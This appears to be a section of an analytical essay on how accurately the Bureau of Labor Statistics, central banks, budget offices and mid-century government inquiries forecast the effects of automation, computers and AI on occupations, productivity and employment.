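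| Round | Broad groups: BLS | Broad groups: no change | Detailed occupations: BLS | Detailed occupations: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| 2008–18 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| 2014–24 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 19.6 | 21.1 |

BLS beat the naive rule every time. For detailed occupations, however, all its research and modeling reduced the error by only 7 to 9 percent. The improvement for broad groups was between 14 and 32 percent. (The rows are not strictly comparable, because Stekler and Thomas used nine broad groups and BLS uses 22.)

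Extending past trends had worked well for the 1980s but did not work for 1988 to 2000. When Stekler and Thomas assumed that the broad groups' shares would change as much in that period as they had between 1976 and 1988, the score was 9.1, worse than assuming no change. Presumably the upheaval of the early 1980s did not continue at the same pace. Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) traced some of their errors for 2000 to assumed increases in automation that did not happen. BLS again projected too few general office clerks, expecting 2,974,000 when the actual count was 3,192,000.

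For someone choosing a career, whether the projections ranked occupations correctly may matter more than the size of the errors. Of the 20 occupations that BLS expected to grow fastest by 2000, six ended up in the top 20. Stekler and Thomas also divided 338 occupations into fifths by projected growth. Of the 67 in the top fifth, 32 finished in the top fifth for actual growth and six in the bottom fifth. The projections were clearly better than chance but unreliable for any one occupation.

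The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports that its 2008–18 projections got the direction right for 78 percent of occupations. They correctly identified which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole only 52 percent of the time, which is about as accurate as random guessing if that figure covers every occupation. BLS projected average growth of 10.1 percent, but the actual figure was 6.7 percent.

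For 2014–24, BLS reports that it had the direction right 86 percent of the time. This looks like an improvement on 78 percent, but it refers to the 22 broad groups instead of detailed occupations. Eighteen of those groups grew. Anyone who had said in 2014 that all 22 would grow would have scored 82 percent without knowing anything about technology or the labor market, so BLS's advantage amounts to about one group. (Its published counts do not quite add up. With two declines projected and four observed, the number of groups it got right has to be even, and 86 percent of 22 is 19.)

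A growing economy hides displacement. If total employment grows by 13 percent and machines cut an occupation's share of jobs by a tenth, the occupation still grows by almost 2 percent. A forecaster who missed the effect of the machines would correctly predict that the occupation would grow.

The direction of change was an equally weak test in the 1984–95 round. BLS projected it correctly for 252 of 348 occupations. It projected declines in only 39 occupations, and 16 of those grew instead. Based on these figures, projecting growth for every occupation would have been correct for between 245 and 268 of them.

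Shares of employment are more informative. The no-change rule's error for each group equals the actual change in that group's share. Between 2014 and 2024, office and administrative support's share of total employment fell by 2.07 percentage points. BLS missed by 1.44 points, so it had projected a fall of about 0.6 points, or 30 percent of the actual fall. The same calculation for 2008–18 gives only 10 percent, although BLS could not match every occupation in that round because the categories had changed.

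BLS understated growth in much the same way. The share of computer and mathematical occupations rose 0.62 points between 2014 and 2024, roughly four times what BLS had projected. Its projection for healthcare practitioners, whose share changed by 0.55 points, was off by only 0.04 points. An aging population creates much of the demand for healthcare, and BLS can count the people who will be 75 in ten years, but it has no comparable data on technologies that employers have yet to adopt.

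### Occupations that writers on automation expected to shrink

Robots and machine learning improved quickly after 2010, and many authors illustrated the threat to employment with particular jobs, such as truck driver or translator. Handel collected 27 of these occupations and found that total employment in them grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, compared with the 7.8 percent BLS had projected.

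Because total employment grew more slowly than BLS had expected, the supposedly threatened occupations had a larger share of all jobs in 2018 than projected, 20.8 percent instead of 20.2 percent. The ten occupations that Handel considered exposed mainly to AI and robots grew by 13.9 percent, against a projected 8.7 percent. The rest, which older computing had also affected, grew by 2.7 percent instead of 7.1 percent, but slower growth in the whole economy accounts for nearly all of that shortfall. Handel saw no reason in these results to think that BLS's projections to 2029 systematically underestimate job losses.

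That conclusion is fair for the group, but large errors for individual occupations cancel out in the total. The table shows some of the worst errors. The first column comes from a slightly narrower survey than the other two.

| Occupation | Change 1999–2009 | Projected 2008–18 | Actual 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |
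| Transportation ticket agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Journalists | −19.6% | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Loan officers | +49.0% | +10.1% | −3.5% |
| Customer service representatives | +22.7% | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Freight, stock and material movers | +4.9% | −0.8% | +27.5% |

The first four occupations had all been shrinking quickly. BLS projected that their losses would slow sharply or reverse, but they continued. Repeating the previous decade's percentage change would have been more accurate than the BLS projection for all four, but very inaccurate for loan officers.

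Not all these losses occurred because technology took over the work. BLS attributes most of the fall in programmers to offshoring. Some programming work probably also moved to people with other titles, since the number of applications software engineers grew by 83.4 percent, more than twice as much as projected. BLS attributes the fall in telemarketers mainly to "do not call" registries and caller ID, a technology that doesn't do a telemarketer's job. Websites did take over much of ticket agents' work. In warehouses, the growth of online shopping created far more work than robots took away.

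### Why projected changes are smaller than actual ones

Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that BLS often gets the direction right but understates total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. He criticizes BLS for projecting that the long decline in secretarial work would level off. His most extreme example is data scientists, whose numbers grew by 553 percent when BLS had projected 23 percent. That comparison needs care because when a job title is new, part of its growth comes from people who did similar work under another name.

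The differences in growth that BLS projected between occupations were about the right size on average, so doubling or tripling its figures would be a mistake. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (2020), by Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compared projected and actual growth in the employment shares of about 100 groups of occupations. The projections explained 16.3 percent of the variation in growth between 2000 and 2010, and 25.6 percent between 2010 and 2019. But when BLS projected that one occupation would grow 10 percentage points faster than another, the first grew about 9 points faster on average in the earlier period and 11 points faster in the later one.

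These two findings are compatible. If R² is the proportion of variation explained and b is the average actual difference for each point of projected difference, then

spread of projections / spread of outcomes = √R² / b

For 2010–19 this gives √0.256 / 1.079, or about 0.47. The projections varied a little less than half as much as the outcomes, close to Heppner's factor of two, and would have been less accurate if BLS had stretched them to match the outcomes' spread. The best forecast for a die roll is always 3.5, even though rolls range from 1 to 6. Similarly, a forecaster who can predict only a quarter of the variation in growth rates should publish projections that vary less than the outcomes.

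The BLS errors in Atalay's data follow a pattern, which is better evidence of bias than modest projections, which do not prove it. He added Frey and Osborne's automation-risk scores, which dated from early in the decade, to the comparison. Among occupations with the same BLS projection, those with a risk score of one grew 16 percentage points less over nine years than those with a score of zero. BLS had therefore underestimated how much less high-risk occupations would grow than others. Adding the scores raised the proportion of variation explained from 25.6 to 33.9 percent, so BLS could have used them to improve its projections. But the scores closely track how routine a job is, so Atalay may have detected the slow effects of ordinary office software more than those of AI.

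This evidence covers one decade, and BLS had underestimated clerical employment in 1995 and 2000. Its clerical record as a whole looks more like repeated errors of timing than a consistent bias. BLS underestimated the effect of computers in 1981, overestimated it in 1984, and underestimated it again after 2008, when its conservative rule for new technologies would have made it less likely to project large losses.

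Turning points are also difficult to project because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) mostly extends past relationships, and a projection changes direction only when demographics or an analyst's judgment supply a reason. In 2010, for example, BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7 percent over the decade, but it fell by almost half. BLS made the opposite error in manufacturing. Its *Industry Projections Evaluation* reports that it projected 11.4 million manufacturing jobs for 2024, slightly fewer than in 2014. There were 12.8 million, because a long decline had ended. Extending the previous decade's trend would have given 8.4 million, so BLS's judgment captured most of the change in trend even though it got the direction wrong.

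BLS has sometimes correctly predicted a reversal in employment. Customer service jobs grew by 32 percent between 2008 and 2018, but BLS projected that they would fall by 2 percent between 2019 and 2029, and they have since been shrinking.

BLS's long-run rankings hold up better than its projections for single occupations. Maxim Massenkoff studied BLS career outlooks published between the 1940s and the 1990s and found that they had the direction right about 70 percent of the time, according to *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of NPR's podcast The Indicator from Planet Money. Occupations in the top third for expected growth grew by an average of 57 percent over two decades, while those in the bottom third still grew by 12 percent. A student who had followed the rankings would usually have done well.

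### The 18 occupations BLS linked to AI

In November 2024, BLS listed 18 occupations in which it could reasonably expect AI to affect employment. The occupations had about 10 million jobs and included customer service representatives, several kinds of secretaries, and sales representatives. According to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, employment in the group fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent.

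A fall of 0.2 percent is about 20,000 jobs, and the figure is that small largely because of one occupation, medical secretaries and assistants. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell by 1.6 percent, or roughly 150,000 jobs, so medical secretaries and assistants must have gained well over 100,000 jobs in a single year. As Savage notes, BLS had projected that they would grow by only 4 percent in the decade to 2034. Either healthcare providers have been hiring much faster than BLS expected, or some of the gain comes from the way employers classify their staff in the survey.

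Leaving out medical secretaries is reasonable if the aim is to detect AI's effect, because growing demand for healthcare could conceal it. But researchers who remove occupations that grew for other reasons should also remove those that shrank for other reasons, which would be much harder. Secretarial jobs were declining long before chatbots. Savage's figures imply an average loss of about 2.5 percent a year over the two decades to 2024. The largest general category of secretaries, which excludes medical, legal and executive ones, shrank by 1.8 percent in the year to May 2025. The two figures come from different surveys, but they give no sign of acceleration.

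Comparing these occupations with total employment therefore gives only weak evidence of AI's effect. Their own earlier trends are a better comparison, and employment in the 17 occupations had also fallen by 1.6 percent in the previous year. The two equal falls could reflect a steady effect of AI, a continuation of older trends, or both. BLS also chose the 18 occupations as examples and warned that the list was not "exhaustive or definitive", so they are not a representative sample of exposed jobs.

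The most striking case is customer service, where employment fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in one year. BLS had projected a fall of 5.5 percent over the decade from 2024 to 2034. If the loss continued at the same rate, about 39 percent of the jobs would be gone by 2034, and the projection would be among BLS's worst for a large occupation. BLS has previously been too pessimistic about this occupation, underestimating its growth between 2008 and 2018 by 14 percentage points. Offshoring or a temporary cut in hiring, as well as AI, could explain one bad year. The May 2025 figures do not show which of these is responsible, and they do not cover what employers have done with AI since.

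## Productivity forecasts by central banks and budget offices

Budget offices and central banks mostly need to forecast output, tax revenue and inflation, and a new technology affects all three mainly by changing productivity. Their old forecasts therefore show how well they anticipated the economic effects of computers. These institutions have little use for forecasts of employment in particular occupations, such as ticket agents, so drawing conclusions about jobs from their forecasts requires a further assumption.

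### Output, productivity and hours

Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so to a close approximation

growth in hours = growth in output − growth in productivity

Suppose a finance ministry expects output to grow by 2 percent a year for ten years and productivity by 1 percent, so it expects hours worked to grow by about 1 percent a year. Now suppose it has missed a technology that makes productivity grow by 2 percent a year instead. The table shows output, productivity and hours after ten years if each starts at 100.

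| | Output | Productivity | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 121.9 | 110.5 | 110.4 |
| Faster productivity, output as forecast | 121.9 | 121.9 | 100.0 |
| Faster productivity, output grows 2.5% a year | 128.0 | 121.9 | 105.0 |
| Faster productivity, output grows 3% a year | 134.4 | 121.9 | 110.2 |

If output grows as the ministry forecast, hours worked do not grow and end up about 9 percent below its forecast. In an economy that starts with 170 million jobs, about the American total, that amounts to nearly 18 million fewer jobs than forecast. But if people spend their higher incomes and output grows by 3 percent a year, hours end up almost exactly where the ministry expected. The same one-point error in productivity growth could therefore accompany a large shortfall in jobs or almost none, so judging the effect on workers also requires knowing output.

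Official forecasters mostly avoid this problem by estimating hours worked first. CBO (2023) estimates potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce, mainly from the potential labor force, capital services, and total factor productivity, the part of output that labor and capital do not explain. Technology enters through the last two, so if CBO underestimates it, its forecasts of output and tax revenue will be too low, but its long-run employment forecast will hardly change. BLS's full-employment assumption has much the same effect.

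### How long forecasters took to notice the computer boom

CBO's *Economic Forecasting Record* (2023) identifies three shifts in the trend of US productivity growth outside farming. Growth averaged 2.8 percent a year in the 25 years before 1974, about 1.5 percent from then until the mid-1990s, more than 3 percent from 1997 to 2005, and 1.4 percent from 2006 to 2022. CBO attributes the 1997 acceleration to faster technological progress, especially in information technology, and to heavy investment in the new equipment. All three shifts caused errors in CBO's output forecasts.

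*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) shows what forecasters believed at the time by collecting the trend estimates that CBO, the CEA and a panel of professional forecasters published each winter. Federal Reserve staff also prepared estimates for the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) traces those through the verbatim transcripts of the committee's meetings. The table combines both sets of estimates, in percent a year.

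| Year | CBO | CEA | Professional forecasters | Fed staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | – |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 (February) |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 (May) |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 (March) |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 (February) |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | – |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 (June) |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | – |

(The Fed staff were estimating the trend over the next year or two and the others looked further ahead, so the last column is only roughly comparable.)

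None of the forecasters in the table predicted the acceleration, and every 1997 estimate is at or below the one from 1995. CBO began raising its estimate in 1998. The CEA's was still 1.3 percent in early 1999, two to four years into the boom, depending on how one dates it. Then all the forecasters raised their estimates at the same time. CBO's and the CEA's estimates peaked in early 2001, just before a recession began in March, and fell the following year, as did the private forecasters'.

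The Fed staff started with the lowest estimate of trend productivity growth and revised it the most. In February 1997 they estimated that productivity had just grown at an annual rate of 2.5 percent, but they cut their estimate of the trend from 1.1 percent to 0.9. Later that year they dismissed growth of 2.5 to 3 percent as "a spurt". In March 1998 they forecast that productivity would fall at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the current quarter, partly because it had run so far above their estimated trend. By August 2000 they had raised the trend estimate to 3.5 percent. In December 2001, with the economy in recession, they lowered it to 1.5 percent for the coming year. Productivity then grew at a rate of more than 5 percent for two quarters.

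The staff's caution in 1997 had a precedent in 1983 and 1984, when they put trend productivity growth at 1 to 1¼ percent a year. Paul Volcker, then the Fed's chairman, called that estimate "pessimistic". He and the president of the Boston Fed pointed out that businesses were investing heavily in electronics and expected great things from it. The staff kept their estimate, and productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year over the decade. They reminded the committee of this episode in 1992. It gave them good reason to discount the stories that committee members again brought in during the 1990s about firms being transformed by computers.

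### Learning from noisy data

The swings in productivity growth from one year to the next are about as large as the shifts in trend that forecasters were trying to detect. One good year is therefore almost worthless as evidence. Edge and colleagues describe how a sensible forecaster might respond with a simple rule, a version of what statisticians call a Kalman filter:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

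The number λ is the share of each surprise that the forecaster treats as a change in the trend. It depends on how much the trend usually moves compared with the noise. Edge and colleagues use 0.115 for annual data, so they assume that the trend's change in a typical year is about an eighth the size of the noise.

If the trend shifts once and then holds steady, the forecaster's error shrinks by 11.5 percent a year and takes almost six years to halve. If the trend jumps from 1.5 to 3 percent, for example, the rule gives an estimate of about 2.2 percent after five years, close to what CBO and the CEA were publishing in early 2000. The uncertainty about λ is wide, though. The error takes more than eight years to halve with the lowest value that Edge and colleagues consider, 0.08, and less than three with the highest, 0.22.

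The rule closely tracked the forecasts in both the 1970s and the 1990s when applied to the productivity figures available each year. The CEA put trend growth at 2.8 percent in 1970, 2.4 in 1974, 2.1 in 1977 and 1.5 in 1979. The CEA took about five years to recognize the full slowdown, but its 1979 estimate was almost exactly right for the next decade and a half.

The good fit suggests that the forecasters handled the statistics well but had little useful knowledge of the technology. The rule uses only past productivity. If economists at CBO or the CEA had learned anything useful about computers from engineers or from the firms installing them, their forecasts should have risen sooner than the rule's, but they did not.

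Better data would have helped somewhat. Revisions to the official productivity figures were unusually large in the late 1990s, and Edge and colleagues find that the rule matches the forecasts only when they apply it to the unrevised figures. But Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) find that later growth changes economists' views of the US productivity trend more than data revisions do. Even with perfect statistics, a forecaster in 1997 would have had to wait for later growth figures.

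### Greenspan in 1996

In mid-1996, unemployment was about 5.5 percent and starting to fall. The Fed's staff believed that inflation would pick up if unemployment went much lower, and a sizable minority of the FOMC wanted to raise interest rates. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), Chairman Alan Greenspan persuaded them to leave the rate at 5.25 percent. He thought that information technology was raising productivity, and that workers were reluctant to ask for large raises because they feared losing their jobs to automation.

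The first published figures contradicted Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan's view that productivity growth was picking up. They showed annual growth falling from 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent a year later, whereas the revised figures show it rising from 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Inflation stayed near 3 percent, core inflation (which excludes food and energy) drifted down, and unemployment fell to 4.7 percent by the end of 1997.

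Greenspan had asked two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to examine the statistics. They found that official data showed productivity in unincorporated service businesses falling by about half a percent a year for two decades, which was hard to believe. Anderson and Kliesen report that this finding delighted Greenspan. But Corrado and Slifman also concluded that the data did not support the claim that productivity growth had accelerated, and the mismeasurement they had found doesn't imply that it had. If statisticians had been understating productivity growth by the same amount for twenty years, growth had been higher all along, and there was no reason to expect inflation to behave differently in 1996.

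Greenspan's better argument relied on profits. Hourly pay and profit margins were both rising while firms were barely raising their prices. Unless some other cost was falling, firms could manage that only by getting more output from each hour of work. Some other costs were falling, though, because imports were getting cheaper. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2012) describes a committee that formed its first impressions from anecdotes and then came to distrust both the data and the forecasts, with Greenspan in the lead.

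Greenspan was right about the direction of productivity when his staff were wrong, and he was right about inflation. But he had been making the same case since December 1992, when he told the committee that better software was at last allowing firms to reorganize around their computers. In March 1993 he judged the pickup "basically real". Even on the earliest dating, the acceleration began in the middle of the decade, so anyone who had set interest rates by his view in 1993 would have been two or more years early. The same kind of evidence, reports from businesses, had misled Volcker in 1984. One success in three such episodes does not establish that these reports predict productivity better than the staff's extrapolations, although it does suggest that the reports contain some useful information.

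Greenspan was also less certain than he is popularly remembered to have been. In December 1995 he presented the idea to the FOMC as a hypothesis that nobody could confirm for five to ten years. The committee raised its interest rate in March 1997, and because inflation was falling, the inflation-adjusted rate rose to about 3 percent that year. By February 1999 he had dropped the part of his explanation that concerned automation. He told the committee that workers' fear of losing their jobs had, if anything, eased, so it could not explain why pay was still growing slowly when unemployment was so low.

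### What the boom did to employment

Unemployment fell to 4 percent, the lowest in three decades, while productivity was accelerating. The Fed staff had been slow to recognize the acceleration, but they had a reasonable idea of why unemployment could fall at the same time. In their models, faster productivity growth raised demand before it raised supply, because firms rushed to invest and households spent more in expectation of higher incomes. Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor, cited a staff estimate in 2000 that an extra 0.2 points of productivity growth would add half a point to demand growth. The staff worried about inflation and labor shortages, and hardly at all about a lack of jobs.

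A forecast of US hours worked based on productivity alone would have done badly in the late 1990s. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck, an economist at the Washington think tank CSIS, puts output growth from 1995 to 2000 at about 5 percent a year, compared with a norm of 3 percent. A forecaster who knew in 1995 that productivity was about to grow by 3 percent a year, but expected normal output growth, would have predicted no growth in hours for five years. Hours actually grew by around 2 percent a year.

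Edge and colleagues suggest that the jobs boom of the 1990s depended on people being slow to notice that productivity growth had risen. In their model, if everyone recognizes at once that productivity will keep growing faster, long-term interest rates rise, firms have too much capital, and investment and employment drop sharply. If people learn gradually, they think the gains are mostly temporary, interest rates rise slowly, and employment booms. This result is theoretical, and other models may differ, but the version with slow learning looks much more like the 1990s. It implies that a technology's effect on jobs could depend partly on how many people believe the forecasts about it.

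### The slowdown after 2004

By early 2004 the estimates of productivity growth had settled at 2.1 to 2.6 percent, between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters had taken years to recognize the boom, and by then it was nearly over. Productivity growth slowed to 1.4 percent from 2006 on. CBO notes that both it and the Federal Reserve tended to underestimate output growth in the 1980s and 1990s and have tended to overestimate it since 2000.

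CBO says that nobody fully understands the productivity slowdown. The 2007–09 recession and the weak recovery explain part of it. Slower labor force growth also reduced investment and perhaps slowed firms' adoption of new technology. None of these causes is a failure to foresee a particular technology. Smartphones and cloud computing spread during the years of slow growth, and a forecaster who had correctly predicted them would probably have been even further off about productivity.

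The recession also made the shift harder to recognize, because productivity follows unusual patterns in slumps. But the learning rule would have adjusted slowly even in a stable economy. If the forecast had started at CBO's 2.2 percent and actual growth had been exactly 1.4 percent every year, the rule would still have produced a forecast of about 1.6 percent after ten years.

### Britain's missing productivity growth

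British output per hour grew by an average of 2.3 percent a year in the three decades before 2008, but by only 0.1 percent a year in the decade that followed. In *‘The rise of the robots’ and ‘productivity pessimism’ can’t both be right*, Adam Corlett (2017) of the Resolution Foundation think tank recalls that after the financial crisis, forecasters in Britain and elsewhere generally assumed the old growth rate would return, perhaps with a period of rapid catching up. Had it returned immediately, British output per hour would have been 24 percent higher by the end of the decade than it was.

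In late 2017 the OBR stopped forecasting a full recovery and cut its forecast of trend growth to no more than 1.2 percent a year, which added £91 billion to its forecast of government borrowing over five years. According to Corlett, the OBR based its projections on past trends, not on any view about future technology. A forecaster using this method must still choose which part of the past to use. The American learning rule would have cut an estimate of 2.3 percent to about 0.7 percent after ten years like those, so at 1.2 percent the OBR was still expecting a partial recovery. However, the rule may be a poor guide to the aftermath of a banking crisis.

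The OBR raised its forecasts of employment and average hours at the same time. Britain had record employment along with very weak productivity growth, so the unexpected effect on workers had been on their pay. The OBR did not expect real wages to return to their pre-crisis peak soon.

Meanwhile, the government's industrial strategy described a technological revolution of unprecedented speed and scale, and a Labour Party commission on the future of work said much the same. Corlett objected that these predictions and the OBR's forecast could not both come true. If machines soon take over a large part of the work people now do, the country will produce as much or more with fewer hours of labor, which means productivity will rise. He found no evidence of such an effect in Britain so far. He also warned that the weak decade did not prove the effect would never come, and quoted the economic historian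 Nicholas Crafts, who had found that forecasters failed to foresee earlier periods of fast growth.

Corlett's argument holds for technological unemployment but is much weaker for displacement. If machines take over the work of ten out of 100 equally productive workers over ten years, with no loss of output, and those ten never work again, output per hour rises by 11 percent, or nearly 1.1 points a year. That is almost all of the 1.2 percent annual growth the OBR forecasts, which leaves very little for every other source of growth, so a forecast of unemployment on this scale conflicts with the OBR's.

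But if the ten find worse jobs, in which they produce £15 an hour, output per hour for the whole group rises by 5 percent, or about half a point a year. Productivity growth can still be only 1.2 percent when a tenth of the workforce has lost jobs to machines, many of them permanently. An official forecast of weak productivity growth therefore doesn't mean that a particular clerk's or driver's job is safe.

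### What CBO and the OBR assume about AI

CBO explicitly accounted for AI in its main economic forecast for the first time in February 2026, according to Luck. Fortune (2026) reports that CBO expects AI to make output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would otherwise have been, which is about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. CBO's typical error in forecasting output growth over five years is twelve times as large.

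CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential output will grow by 2.1 percent a year until 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036, because productivity growth slows. CBO expects productivity to grow faster than it did over the past decade, but its allowance for AI doesn't produce a boom because it mostly offsets weaknesses elsewhere, such as a labor force that is hardly growing.

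CBO (2026) lists generative AI among the forces supporting output growth in 2027 and 2028 but does not mention it in its account of the labor market. It projects that employers will add 105,000 jobs a month in 2026, 31,000 in 2027 and 42,000 in 2028. The figures for 2027 and 2028 are very low, but CBO attributes the weak labor force growth behind them mainly to lower immigration. It expects the share of people in the labor force to fall from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036 because of changes in the makeup of the population. Its projected unemployment rate for 2032 is its estimate of the normal rate.

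In CBO's forecast, AI raises output by 1 percent without reducing hours worked. If output stayed the same instead, a 1 percent productivity gain would mean about 1.7 million fewer jobs. CBO's usual method assumes this cannot happen in the long run, so its unemployment figures don't show that its economists examined the possibility and rejected it.

In the OBR's displacement scenario, unemployment settles 1.4 percentage points higher than in its central forecast, with the same output. If hours per worker and the size of the labor force do not change, producing that output with fewer people requires productivity to be about 1.5 percent higher, or 0.3 points of extra growth a year over a five-year forecast. British productivity growth fell short of expectations by far more than that in the 2010s, so a technology could raise unemployment by this much without making the productivity figures look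 unusual.

Whether AI is already affecting American productivity is disputed, and the answer matters for both interest rates and budgets. Luck reports that productivity growth averaged 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has averaged 2.4 percent since 2022. The advocacy group Employ America uses a longer period and gets 1.9 percent, and it accuses the Fed of barely noticing the change. By September 2026, however, a key question in the San Francisco Fed's *FedViews* (2026) was whether the gains were a lasting benefit of AI or a temporary boost.

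Luck thinks the recent productivity gains are temporary. Since 2022 output has grown about as fast as before while growth in hours worked has slowed, whereas in the 1990s output accelerated. He finds that growth in hours slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus staff through 2021, and that none of six measures of exposure to AI predicts where it slowed. Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

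That is the more convincing reading of the data up to the middle of 2026. But Luck compares recent figures, which statisticians will keep revising, with figures for the 1990s that they have already revised. In 1996, the first published figures did not show an acceleration that was under way. His industry data also stop in 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI.

Under the learning rule, a forecaster who started with a trend estimate of 1.3 percent and saw three years of productivity growth at 2.4 percent would raise the estimate by about 0.3 points, whether the gains came from AI or from employers shedding surplus staff. If they came from shedding staff, the revision would be a mistake, and it would take years of slower growth to undo.

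Such mistakes are expensive. Luck cites CBO's estimate that a change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth changes the federal deficit by about $300 billion over a decade, and warns that misreading the recent gains could add $2.2 trillion to borrowing. The larger figure implies an error of about 0.7 points a year and assumes a complete reversal of the part of the productivity acceleration that came from slower growth in hours. By comparison, CBO's allowance for AI is worth only about $300 billion.

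The White House expects output to grow by 3.0 percent a year over the 11 years covered by the federal budget, while CBO expects 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. The two forecasts are not fully comparable, because the administration assumes that Congress will adopt the president's proposals and CBO does not. CBO expects the population to grow by only 0.3 percent a year, so unless many more people go to work, nearly all of the growth the administration forecasts would have to come from productivity. CBO's allowance for AI would cover about a twelfth of the gap between the two growth forecasts.

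## Official inquiries into automation and microelectronics, 1955 to 1985

Budget offices estimate productivity every year but say little about the machines behind it. From 1955 to the early 1980s, several governments set up official inquiries, asking politicians, civil servants or outside experts how automatic machinery, and later the microprocessor, would affect employment. Those appointed questioned manufacturers and unions and reasoned at length about who would lose work and where new work might come from, but they seldom gave numerical forecasts with dates. We can still check whether the mechanisms they described operated, and a few of them also gave figures.

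### The 1955 hearings

In October 1955 a subcommittee of the US Congress's Joint Committee on the Economic Report held nine days of hearings on automation. The full committee was legally required to study employment and production, and it wanted to know how automation would affect jobs and investment in the long run. Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, gave some of the gloomiest testimony. According to Time's *Automation*, he described an engine-block line where 41 workers did a job that had once required 117, and he warned of mass unemployment if the government failed to plan.

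In *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report expected automation to directly affect only a small part of the labor force. It expected little effect on most workers in trade, finance and government, from shipping clerks to bus drivers. It thought makers of the new machines would hire some of the displaced workers, but it had more confidence in the jobs created around cheap mass-produced goods, such as television repair. It also expected hardship among middle-aged workers with obsolete skills and in towns that depended on one industry. Diesel locomotives, for example, had already contributed to persistent unemployment in Altoona, Pennsylvania.

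The witnesses gave no dates or quantities for any of this, but their disagreement about the working week is easy to check. Union leaders expected it to shorten markedly, while most industrialists expected little change in the near term. The manufacturing week was about 40 hours in both 1955 and 1985.

The subcommittee worried most about a shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers, which nearly all its witnesses agreed was a threat. Eleven years later, however, a national commission thought the economy had become less likely to run out of educated people. The share of workers who had finished high school had risen from 43 percent in 1952 to 57.5 percent in 1965.

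The subcommittee was right that factory workers would bear most of the early losses. By 1966 there were 700,000 fewer factory production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. White-collar work had grown from 35 percent of employment in 1947 to 44 percent in 1964. The subcommittee's list of safe occupations remained accurate for about a generation.

The subcommittee had also warned that a recession would make the adjustment much more painful. Unemployment had averaged about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War. It then rose and settled at a higher level in each successive recovery, which some people blamed on automation.

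### The National Commission of 1966

In July 1964, senators met to hear the secretaries of commerce and labor discuss proposals for a commission on automation (Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower, *Nation's Manpower Revolution*, 1964). In August, Congress passed a law creating the commission and told it to look ten years ahead. Its members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and Thomas Watson of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

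*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, rejected the idea that the country would soon produce so much with so little labor that paid work would become obsolete. The Commission judged that the pace of technological change had increased and might increase further, but it expected no "sharp break" in the next decade. It did not expect economy-wide productivity to grow much faster than the postwar rate of 2.8 percent a year.

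The Commission based part of its case on the delay between discovery and commercial use. In a sample of 20 major innovations, the time from basic discovery to commercial introduction had fallen from 37 years early in the century to 14 years after the Second World War. Because 14 years was still a long delay, the Commission concluded that most discoveries that would matter economically by 1975 must already be in commercial development. The microprocessor is consistent with this reasoning, since it appeared unexpectedly in the early 1970s but had hardly affected employment by 1975.

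The Commission's central argument was that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Machines largely determine which workers lose their jobs, and total demand determines how many people are unemployed and for how long. It set this out as arithmetic:

change in unemployment rate ≈ productivity growth + labor force growth − annual fall in hours − output growth

Output grew by 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, and the Commission calculated that an extra 0.4 points a year would have kept unemployment from rising. Over seven years that gap adds up to 2.8 points, close to the actual rise in unemployment from 2.9 percent to about 5.6 percent. The Commission's calculation for the coming decade was more worrying than the report's reassuring reputation suggests. It expected the labor force to grow by nearly 2 percent a year, so output would have to grow by more than 4 percent a year just to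 hold unemployment steady, and the economy had seldom sustained more than 3.5 percent.

The main rival explanation was structural unemployment, meaning that the new jobs required skills the unemployed did not have. The Fed and the CEA had argued over this from 1961 to 1964. The Commission answered with evidence from the expansion that followed the 1964 tax cut. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. If the least educated had been unemployable in a modern economy, more spending should have helped them least. The Commission pictured workers in a line, with those employers liked best at the front, and employers reaching further back as demand rises.

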